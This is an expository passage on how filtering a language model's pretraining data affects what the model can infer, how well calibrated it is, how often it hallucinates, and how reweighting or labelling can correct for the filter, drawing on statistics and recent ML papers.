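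How well a deletion works depends on how much the remaining text constrains the missing item. Hiding the name of Paris achieves little if the text still gives its distances from other known cities, because only one place fits them all. A password or the exact temperature for a reaction may be impossible to infer from the rest of the corpus. In that case, $P(z\mid K)=P(z)$, where $z$ is the deleted item and $K$ is the remaining text, and even a perfect reasoner can't do better than its initial guess. Most dangerous subjects probably contain both kinds of information, so a filter should be better at removing the arbitrary details than the general principles.

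### Evidence chosen by a rule

The choice of which text to keep can also be informative. *Filtered Evidence*, a page on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer never lies but doesn't tell the buyer everything. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If the buyer takes each fact at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe anything. Yudkowsky argues that the buyer should treat the arguer's decision to mention the stamp as evidence, along with the stamp itself.

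Suppose a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how that person chose which flips to report.

| The reporter's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 0.89 |
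| If there are at least three heads, report three of them at random | 0.59 |
| Report every head and no tails | 0.06 |

Zack Davis works out the highest and lowest figures in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), and the same method gives the middle one. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so three heads alone give odds of 8 to 1. If the reporter mentions every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16. Under the middle rule, the report shows only that at least three flips were heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% with one that favours tails.

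Davis points out that selective reporting never misleads an ideal reasoner who knows the rule, but can badly mislead one who is wrong about it. Knowing the rule is not always enough for an exact answer. Calculating the 0.06 also requires knowing that there were ten flips, and a model trained on a truncated sample sees the heads but not the total number of flips.

The Monty Hall problem shows the same thing with a single observation. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors. A player picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the player didn't pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching and staying are equally good. If he opens a door only when the player has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

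### Coarsening at random

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when a person can safely ignore the rule. Suppose someone learns that the truth lies in a set $U$ of possibilities. The simple approach is to rule out everything outside $U$ and keep the relative probabilities of what remains. This gives the right answer when

$$P(\text{told }U\mid w)=P(\text{told }U\mid w')$$

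for any two possibilities $w$ and $w'$ in $U$ that had some chance of being true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. It extends the idea of data missing at random to information that is vague instead of absent.

In the usual version of Monty Hall, the condition can't hold for both of the host's possible announcements. Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 2, which leaves doors 1 and 3. If the prize is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2, so the condition requires that he also always open door 2 when the prize is behind door 1. But then if he ever opens door 3, the prize must be behind door 2, while the simple approach gives door 2 only a 50% chance. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is guaranteed only when the possible announcements never overlap.

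A theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins matters more for training data. It shows that observations alone can never refute the condition, because any pattern of announcements could have come from a rule that satisfies it. Ruling out the condition takes outside knowledge, such as knowing that the host never reveals the prize.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) studies how to update well when the rule is partly unknown. In Monty Hall, the host may prefer one door when he has a choice. Whatever his preference, the player's first door has at most a 50% chance of hiding the prize, so switching is never worse than staying. The odds rule can give similar bounds for filtered text. In the drug example, the distress filter left 20 fatal accounts among 830. Suppose the only information about the filter is that it kept fatal accounts at between one tenth and the full rate for other accounts. A model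 could then place the original fatality rate between 2.4% and 20%.

### Demski's argument

Abram Demski's 2020 post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that accounting perfectly for how a speaker selects evidence can be impossible, even when the speaker is easy to predict. Demski imagines a listener who hears statements from a speaker who may be selective but never lies. The listener believes whatever the speaker says, and never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. The listener also gives a nonzero probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate. Demski argues that no program can compute beliefs that meet all these conditions.

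Suppose a speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic one by one, and the listener eventually becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will recite all of them. The listener must then give every theorem a probability above 50% and every statement that arithmetic refutes a probability below 50%. But logicians have proved that no program can separate all provable statements from all refutable ones. So even if the listener can easily predict the next statement, the listener can't compute everything that the whole list implies.

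This rules out a perfect method, but a filter is usually much simpler than the worst case, and a rough correction might be good enough. A 2023 reply, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, describes a more everyday difficulty, in which two camps of news sources each report selectively and nobody knows how reliable each source is. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. Whichever camp the reader believes, its picture of the world then supports the reader's trust in it.

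### Whether a model could allow for its own filter

A model faces a similar problem with its corpus. To correct for a filter, it would have to estimate the retention rates and apply the odds rule in reverse. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, because the loss has no term for the rule that selected the text. The 830 drug accounts fit a 10% fatality rate with a filter that deletes most deaths just as well as they fit a 2.4% rate with no filter, and the loss is the same either way.

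A model could also learn about the filter from papers about filtering, which a large corpus may include. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and the model replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain data they encounter later. A model trained on papers about filters that remove distressing stories might therefore infer that its corpus understates how often people die.

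A model that has read a description of a filter could use that description to infer what is missing only if the model knew that it applied to its own corpus, and roughly how much the filter had deleted. Developers rarely publish how much their filters delete. They usually publish details about a model after collecting its training text, so the corpus is more likely to describe the filters used for earlier models. A blocklist might also remove a paper that explains it, if the paper quotes enough of the listed terms.

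Models can sometimes describe traits they acquired in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* mentions models that learned to choose risky options and then reported being risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to write insecure code and said so when asked. In both cases, the training examples showed the trait. A deleted document never affects the model's parameters, so it leaves no such trait for the model to report.

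The remaining text may still contain traces of what was removed, such as replies to a missing comment or citations of a missing paper. A textbook might give a fatality rate of 10% while the stories left in the corpus suggest 2.4%. Filtering could explain that mismatch, but so could reporting bias or an outdated textbook. Yudkowsky warns people not to dismiss every unwelcome argument as filtered, and a model that treated every gap in its knowledge as censorship would make the same kind of mistake.

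Models have also been poor at noticing omissions in text they can see. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71% on a score that combines precision and recall, although a simple program could do the task perfectly. Three of the models also tried to find lines added to poems, and scored nearly 99.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which looks up relevant positions in the text, has no position to look up when something is absent.

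Those models are from early 2025, and current ones probably do better, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models still miss omissions when they check clinical notes. An automatic search for a better checking prompt produced an instruction to list what a note should contain and look for each item. A model could examine its own knowledge of a subject in a similar way, but filtering its training data may also have removed the knowledge it would need to write the list.

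### What a placeholder adds

In AbsenceBench, putting a marker in place of each missing part raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67% to 83% and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40% to 62%. Placing the markers requires knowing what is missing, so a developer who filters a corpus could use this method, but someone checking a clinical note for omissions could not. The markers in AbsenceBench were in the prompt, along with the complete original, so the result doesn't show that markers in training text would help a model infer what was removed.

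In principle, marking deletions would give a model useful information. Suppose the distress filter replaced each deleted drug account with a note saying that it had removed an account of this interaction. The model would then have 20 fatal accounts, 810 others and 170 markers. The original fatality rate would have to be between 2%, if none of the deleted accounts were fatal, and 19%, if all of them were. Without the markers, the model couldn't work out this range from the remaining text.

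A bare marker in place of a whole document would reveal much less, because the model couldn't infer the document's subject. The token placeholders that Rathi and Radford used keep the surrounding text, so the subject is often clear. But Rathi and Radford didn't train their models to predict the placeholders, so the models didn't have to learn when they occur. Training the models to predict them would add the missing term to the loss. The models would then learn how likely a deletion is in each context, but not whether the filter deletes one outcome more often than another.

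The surrounding text may also reveal what a marker hides. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested ways of disguising people and organisations in prompts that identify them by context, such as a description of a job and a spouse's employer. In a sample of 20 prompts, a small model judged that at least 95% still identified the same person or organisation after the disguising, no fewer than before it. The test used prompts rather than training data, but a sentence with a gap could give a model the same kind of clue.

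### An experiment that could settle it

The coin task in *Connecting the Dots* would make a cheap test of whether a model can allow for its own filter. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a filter deletes five in every twelve tails. Heads then make up 80% of the remaining flips. Researchers could fine-tune four groups of models:

- One group trains on the remaining flips alone.
- Another also trains on documents that correctly describe the filter, without giving the coin's true bias.
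- A third trains on documents that falsely claim the filter deleted heads at that rate.
- The last trains on the flips with a marker in place of each deleted one.

Models that ignore the filter should all estimate the chance of heads at 80%, while models that use the description should estimate 70% if it is true and 87% if it is false. The false description is important because a model that simply became less confident might also drift from 80% towards 70%, but it wouldn't move up to 87%. With markers and no description, the data are consistent with any chance from 70% to 82.5%. The researchers should also include an unfiltered coin that lands heads 80% of the time, to test whether the models infer a deletion that never happened.

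None of the studies above ran this test. It would need newer models or many fine-tuned copies, because GPT-3.5 was not very accurate on the original coin task. If the models given the true description still answered 80%, that would suggest they had learned about the filter and about the coin without connecting the two. A positive result would justify a more expensive version, in which researchers filter a pretraining corpus and check whether the model applies the correction when nobody mentions the filter.

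## Confidence and calibration after removal

A model that can't infer what a filter removed could still limit the damage by being unsure about it. Researchers judge this by calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often it turns out to be right. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

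Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

The most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.10.

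### Calibrated to which distribution

A language model's calibration holds only for a particular source of questions or text. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus, so a model trained on filtered text becomes calibrated to that text, even if it doesn't match it exactly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses it rates above some threshold, simply rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss.

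The distress filter from the drug-interaction example kept 20% of fatal accounts and 90% of the others. If a model matches the filtered text exactly for every type of patient, the odds of death in the unfiltered text are 4.5 times the odds the model gives.

| Probability of death the model gives | Frequency in filtered text | Frequency before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% |
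| 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |

A developer who tested this model on unused pages from the filtered corpus would measure a calibration error of zero. But if the original accounts reflected what happens to patients, all of the model's probabilities would be too low, some by more than 30 percentage points.

Base models, which have had no post-training, come fairly close to this ideal on ordinary questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration by grouping together answers that mean the same thing. Nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper did not test subjects that had been filtered out of the training data.

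### Estimating what a sample has missed

Deleting a whole subject from the training data leaves the model no frequencies in that subject to learn incorrectly. The concern is then how often people will ask about something the model has never seen. Statisticians call the probability that the next item is new the "missing mass", and they can estimate it from the sample itself.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and ten of them are of species that appear in the log only once. Take any sighting out and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had made only the other 99. It would have been new if its species appears once, which is true of ten sightings in 100. The birdwatcher should therefore expect about one in ten future sightings to be a new species. If $N_1$ is the number of items seen exactly once in a sample of $n$, the estimate is

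$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. It works for any distribution of species and is accurate for large samples. With 100,000 items, a bound that Kalai and Vempala use puts the estimate within about 2.3 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

The birdwatcher's reasoning assumes that the next sighting comes from the same place as the log.

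### Why calibrated models make false statements

Kalai and Vempala used the estimate to explain some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 factual statements, counting repeats, and 20,000 of them occur only once. The missing mass is then about 20%. Suppose also that the facts are arbitrary, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, so nothing in the corpus helps anyone guess the missing ones.

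A calibrated model can't put all its probability on statements it has seen, because those make up only 80% of the text it is imitating. It has to give about 20% to statements it hasn't seen. Far more of those are false than true, and the model can't tell which are which, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The exact result, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{rate of false statements}\;\ge\;\frac{N_1}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

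Here $e^{-s}$ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. With $\delta$ at 1% and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms add up to about two percentage points in this example. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore make false statements at least 18% of the time.

This result uses "calibrated" in a special sense, comparing how often the model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in natural text. The miscalibration term measures how far the model's probabilities are from those obtained by grouping statements that the model generates about equally often and spreading each group's true probability evenly among its members.

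The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, with at most one fact in each and no falsehoods.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

The first two assumptions mostly make the model's job easier, and Kalai and Vempala expect more false statements under realistic conditions. The last assumption is the most restrictive. It excludes facts that follow from a rule the model can learn, such as which of two numbers is larger. The bound also doesn't explain why models invent academic references, since most real papers appear in several places online and a model sees few of them only once.

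Kalai and Vempala also show that a much stronger bound is impossible in general. They describe a crude algorithm that spreads a total probability of $N_1/n$ evenly over unseen statements and the rest evenly over seen ones. The algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements never exceeds $N_1/n$.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid, given a mix of half valid answers and half random errors. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model's error rate when writing answers is at least twice its error rate when judging them. For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays there appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays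 wrong. But the correction for sample size is much cruder in this version. It is 33 percentage points for 100,000 examples, which is enough to cancel the 20% bound, and 1.5 points for 100 million.

These errors are inevitable only for a model that has to imitate its corpus. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and returned "I don't know" for everything else.

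### Tests of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often facts repeat in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each word from only the one before, and trained each on 10,000 short statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The error rate stayed below the share of facts seen once because the models also became less calibrated.

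Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when more of the facts were repeated. In one experiment, they also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the final stage of fine-tuning. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, with no loss of accuracy on direct questions. This fits the theory, since miscalibration lowers the bound. But the same treatment increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, which improved only when the repetition came early in training. The size of the effects also varied too much between models for the bound to be a precise forecast.

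In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (November 2026) relax the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They argue that in science, existing knowledge makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. They fine-tuned two open models to propose materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. A higher share led to more correct proposals of materials that were absent from the training data. It also led to more false proposals when the test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training data.

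If a model's guesses about unseen facts are right with probability $\gamma$, it makes on average $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ correct guesses for every wrong one. When $\gamma$ is 1/4, that is one correct guess for every three wrong ones. A model trained on data from which a subject was removed could be in a similar position, since related text may make some of its guesses about that subject better than chance.

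### Missing mass after a deletion

None of these experiments removed a subject from the training data, but arithmetic shows how removal would affect the estimate. Suppose a filter deletes one subject from the corpus of 100,000 statements. The subject accounts for 20,000 of those statements, 5,000 of which occur once, and no facts about it remain elsewhere.

| | Statements | Seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Missing mass over the original range of questions |
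|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 20% |
| After | 80,000 | 15,000 | 18.75% | 35% |

The estimate of how much is missing falls, so the corpus looks slightly more complete than before. But if people go on asking the original range of questions, the model hasn't seen the answers to 35% of them. The deleted subject accounts for 20% of the questions, and the model has seen none of those answers. It also hasn't seen the answers to 18.75% of the rest, which is 15% of the total.

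The two figures differ because the estimate assumes that the sample and the questions come from one source. It correctly gives the chance that another statement from the filtered source would be new. The questions come from a wider source. If a share $w$ of them concern the deleted subject, the missing mass is

$$w+(1-w)\hat M$$

Here $w$ should be the subject's share of people's questions, not its share of the corpus. When that share is 1%, the missing mass is 19.6%, so the deletion hardly affects the average user. For someone who asks about the deleted subject half the time, the missing mass is 59%.

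The bound on false statements also misses errors about the deleted subject. A model calibrated to the filtered corpus rarely brings up that subject unprompted, and its minimum rate of false statements falls slightly along with the estimate. A test that counts errors in free writing could therefore rate the filtered model as more truthful. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data as a separate cause of error, and their bound on arbitrary facts doesn't measure it.

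Incomplete deletion is easier to detect than complete deletion, which leaves no statements to count. Suppose the subject's 15,000 repeated statements were 5,000 facts stated three times each, and the filter deletes 90% of all the subject's statements at random. About 2,000 statements remain, and roughly 1,700 of them occur only once. The estimate for this subject alone rises from 25% to 86%, correctly indicating that most of its facts are missing.

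Deduplication causes the opposite error. If a developer kept exactly one copy of every statement, the estimate would be 100%, even though the corpus had lost no facts.

### Doubt and fluent error

Missing mass measures how often a question falls outside what a model has seen, but it doesn't determine how the model responds. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

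A model can produce a wrong date in two ways. It might spread its probability evenly over the calendar, giving each day about 1 in 365. These probabilities would reflect the right amount of doubt, but the model would still output a single date without any sign of that doubt. Or it might give 60% to one wrong date, perhaps because it has confused one person with another. A reader who sees a single answer can't tell these cases apart. Someone who asks repeatedly, or can inspect the probabilities, will notice the doubt in the first case but be misled in the second.

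Removing a subject from the training data could lead a model to make either uncertain or confident errors about it. A question full of unfamiliar names gives the model little to base an answer on, so its probabilities may spread across many answers. A question in everyday words can resemble text on other subjects, and the model may confidently give an answer that belongs to one of them. Rathi and Radford scored their models' false medical answers for correctness, relevance and coherence, but not for confidence, so their results don't show which kind of error was more common.

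### Models trained without names

One experiment from July 2026 suggests that removing knowledge can improve calibration. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with numbered labels, such as "person 184". A name kept the same label throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so a model couldn't accumulate facts about an entity across documents. The software that replaced the names missed 10% to 13% of them. Cohen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the version with labels.

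The method removed nearly all recall of facts about named things. On one test of factual knowledge, a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.8% and its knowledgeless counterpart scored 3.7%. When the test supplied a passage containing the answer, the knowledgeless model scored 45.6% and the standard model scored 38.9%.

Cohen and colleagues measured calibration on questions of this second kind. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

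| Training tokens | Calibration error, standard / knowledgeless | Brier score, standard / knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 / 0.091 | 0.214 / 0.187 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 / 0.083 | 0.205 / 0.179 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 / 0.076 | 0.198 / 0.171 |

The knowledgeless models also behaved more cautiously. When a search engine supplied passages, they declined to answer 19% of one set of questions, compared with 11% for the standard models, and gave more correct answers overall. Randomly corrupting the training text instead of removing names improved performance only marginally, so the knowledgeless models' improvement probably isn't a general effect of training on damaged text.

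A plausible explanation is that a standard model draws on both its memory and the passage, and becomes overconfident when a partly memorized fact conflicts with the passage. Without that memory, a model's confidence depends only on how well the passage answers the question.

Cohen and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of each answer's first token, which may account for part of the gain. In the knowledgeless models, a person's whole name is a single token, but in the standard models the first token may be only a first name or part of one. A standard model can therefore give "John" a high probability without giving a high probability to any one full name. This would overstate the standard models' confidence in their complete answers.

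The test was also easier than ordinary use of a filtered model. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each set of questions and replaced the names in the test questions too, so the test text resembled what the knowledgeless models had trained on. Their training text also covered every subject, with only the names missing. The experiment shows that a model can be well calibrated about a passage without remembering facts about the people in it, but not what happens when someone asks about a deleted subject without supplying a passage.

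### Other comparisons

No published study appears to compare the calibration of matched models on a subject that was filtered out of one model's pretraining data. Two comparisons come close. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on either RefinedWeb, a general web corpus, or FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. They measured the correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy across several tests. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, using FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb lowered this correlation from 0.68 to -0.12 in models with 240 million parameters, but raised it by 0.16 in models with a billion.

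That reversal may be noise, because each correlation covers only four tests. The measure can also miss overconfidence entirely, since a model that is 20 percentage points too confident on every test has a perfect correlation. And the two corpora differ in more than the educational filter.

The other comparison is better controlled but took place during fine-tuning. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on all available articles with one fine-tuned only on those with permissive licences. Filtering by licence lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points but changed the calibration error by only 0.0007, with a confidence interval of about 0.01 either way. A licence probably has little to do with an article's findings, so the filter would not have selected articles by subject or outcome. In theory, such a filter should leave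 a model less informed but no worse calibrated. However, both models also went through temperature scaling, which raises or lowers all of a model's confidence levels together and could have hidden a difference in calibration.

### What post-training can repair

Ordinary post-training tends to worsen calibration, regardless of what the training data contains. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1%, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.74% to that error.

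Changing the fine-tuning can reverse some of this. In label smoothing, the model trains towards a probability of about 90% for the right answer instead of 100%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this lowered Mistral-7B's calibration error on MMLU from 0.134 to 0.094, and the smaller Gemma2-2B's from 0.343 to 0.125, with hardly any change in accuracy.

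Such methods reduce overconfidence in general, but they don't account for which subjects a filter removed. Suppose a model is 80% confident on every question and right 80% of the time on ordinary subjects, but only 30% of the time on a deleted one. If 5% of the test questions concern the deleted subject, overall accuracy is 77.5% and the calibration error is only 2.5 percentage points. Lowering the model's confidence to 77.5% on every question brings the measured error to zero, but the model is still 47.5 points too confident on the deleted subject. A developer would have to test that subject separately to find the problem.

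Training a model to abstain can address the deleted subject directly, provided that the training rewards abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model always scores at least as well by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $p$ then expects to score

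$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, and zero if it abstains. The first is larger only when $p$ is above $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

Cohen and colleagues trained their models to abstain. They fine-tuned the models on half of the examples, tested them on the other half, changed every wrong answer there to "I don't know the answer", and fine-tuned the models again on the result. Compared with simply abstaining below a confidence threshold, this training raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 41.6% to 52.7% for the standard models and from 59.0% to 73.6% for the knowledgeless models, averaged over five pairs of models. Recall, which reflects how many questions the models still answered, fell by about five points in both groups.

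A developer who kept a record of the deleted text could use it to write questions on the subject and train the model to decline them. This wouldn't restore the knowledge, because the training needs only the questions, not the answers. Rathi and Radford's success in teaching a model to refuse medical questions suggests this approach can work, at least when the subject has a distinctive vocabulary. In the example with 100,000 statements, a model that abstained perfectly would make no false statements, but it would decline 35% of the original questions instead of 20%. It would no longer be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it would have stopped imitating its corpus, but its confidence in the answers it did give could still be accurate.

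Abstention helps much less when a filter has distorted a subject without removing it. In the drug-interaction example, the model gives the patient a 97.6% chance of survival, so it would pass a confidence target of 95% and answer that the patient will live. The unfiltered accounts support only 90%, so it should have abstained. The model has read hundreds of accounts of the interaction, so the question doesn't look unfamiliar to it. Training could correct this only with examples that reflect the true death rate, and a developer who had those could teach the model the rate itself.

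## Correcting for removal: reweighting, labels and added context

Developers can keep a record of what they filter out, which a model trained on the filtered text lacks. They can compare the filtered corpus with the original to estimate how far the filter shifted the frequencies in the text, then adjust the training to compensate. They can also keep the unwanted material and change how the model learns from it.

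### Weights that undo a shift

The simplest correction is to count some of the kept items more than once. In the drug-interaction example, the distress filter kept 20 of the fatal accounts (20%) and 810 of the others (90%). If each fatal account counts 4.5 times (90% divided by 20%), the 20 accounts count as 90, and the fatality rate returns to 90 in 900, or 10%.

To apply this to a whole corpus, let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss on an item of kind $x$. The developer wants to minimise the average loss over the original corpus but can train only on kept items. The two averages are equal if each kept item's loss is multiplied by an importance weight $w(x)$:

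$$\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x\mid\text{kept})\,w(x)\,\ell(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{kept}\mid x)}$$

An item's weight is the filter's overall retention rate divided by the retention rate for that kind of item. The weight is 4.15 for fatal accounts and 0.92 for the others, which gives the ratio of 4.5 above.

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the estimated fatality rate rises from 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, because the estimate now depends mostly on 20 accounts. With all 1,000 accounts, the standard error was 0.9 points.

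A developer rarely knows the retention rate for every kind of item, but a classifier can estimate the weights directly. Draw equal numbers of items from the unfiltered and filtered corpora, and train the classifier to predict which corpus each came from. For an ideal classifier,

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x)}{p(x\mid\text{kept})}=w(x)$$

Fatal accounts make up 10% of the unfiltered corpus and 2.4% of the filtered one, so the classifier would give a fatal account about a 0.81 probability of coming from the unfiltered corpus. Dividing that probability by the probability that it came from the filtered corpus, about 0.19, gives the weight of roughly 4.15.

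OpenAI used this method to correct the training data for DALL·E 2, and illustrated it with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats and one third show dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, and restores the even split.

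To test the weights on the real data, OpenAI recounted the caption words, multiplying each occurrence by the weight of its image. The shift shrank for most of the words it checked. For "man" and "woman", reductions of 14% and 6% became 1% and –1%, so one word ended up slightly rarer than in the unfiltered captions and the other slightly more common. It isn't clear which is which, because OpenAI first gives the 14% reduction for "woman" but later lists the two words in the opposite order. A 14% reduction for "woman" fits better with the fact that the filtered model drew more men. Either way, the ratio of "man" to "woman" ended up within about 2% of its original value, compared with a 9% shift before the correction.

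OpenAI also fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights. It reports that the fine-tuned model's images matched the unfiltered model's much more closely on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias, but it gives no counts. OpenAI meant the weights to restore the unfiltered model's balance of men and women, not to make the numbers equal.

### Why the classifier had to be weak

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear one built on a small version of CLIP. It explains that a more powerful one might learn the exact rule the filters followed.

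The formula for the weights shows why that would defeat the purpose. A filter with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision about the same image, so every image in the filtered collection had a retention rate of 1. A classifier that could detect this would give them all the same weight, $P(\text{kept})$, which is about 0.95 when a filter removes 5% of the data. Equal weights don't change the mix of images, and the images that need more weight have been deleted.

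A weaker classifier can distinguish only broad categories, such as pictures of women outdoors. When a category is rarer after filtering, the classifier gives extra weight to every remaining image in it, so the kept images stand in for deleted ones that resemble them. A classifier too weak to distinguish even broad categories will give every image a weight near 1, which also corrects nothing. OpenAI doesn't report how it chose a strength between these extremes.

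The examples given extra weight differ from the ones they replace. If the filter had removed mostly large dogs, doubling the remaining dogs would restore the number of dogs but not the mix of breeds. For OpenAI this was an advantage, because it wanted more pictures of women without bringing back the explicit ones. It would be a drawback in the drug example if the filter kept only the least distressing deaths, because the model would learn how often patients die but get a misleading picture of how they die.

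### What weights can't restore

Reweighting works only if the filter kept at least some items of every kind that the developer wants to restore:

$$P(\text{kept}\mid x)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad p(x)>0$$

Reweighting requires every kind of account to have some chance of surviving the filter, which statisticians call the overlap condition. If a filter deletes every account of a death, the formula gives those accounts an infinite weight, but none remain in the data to be weighted.

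Weights become unreliable well before that point. In an earlier example, a filter deleted 98% of 100 fatal accounts and 95% of 900 others, leaving 2 and 45. Counting each remaining fatal account 2.5 times brings the fatal share back to 10%. But if one more fatal account had passed the filter, the corrected share would be 14%, and with one fewer it would be 5%.

Large weights may also encourage memorisation, since giving a document a weight of 50 is much like including 50 copies of it. OpenAI found that earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly, and that all of those images had many near-duplicates in the training data.

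The timing of the correction may matter too. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, using original data for part of the training and gender-balanced data for the rest. Ending with balanced data, even for only 10% of the training, largely corrected the models' tendency to favour one gender in pictures that gave no evidence of either. Links between gender and occupation faded only gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data. OpenAI applied its weights by fine-tuning a model already trained on the filtered images, and the pictures for "a ceo" reflect a link between gender and occupation. However, CLIP doesn't generate images, so an image generator may behave differently.

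### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the unwanted text and labelled it. They scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before it. They trained the model on all the text, markers included, and then had it generate text after a "good" marker. They call this method conditional training.

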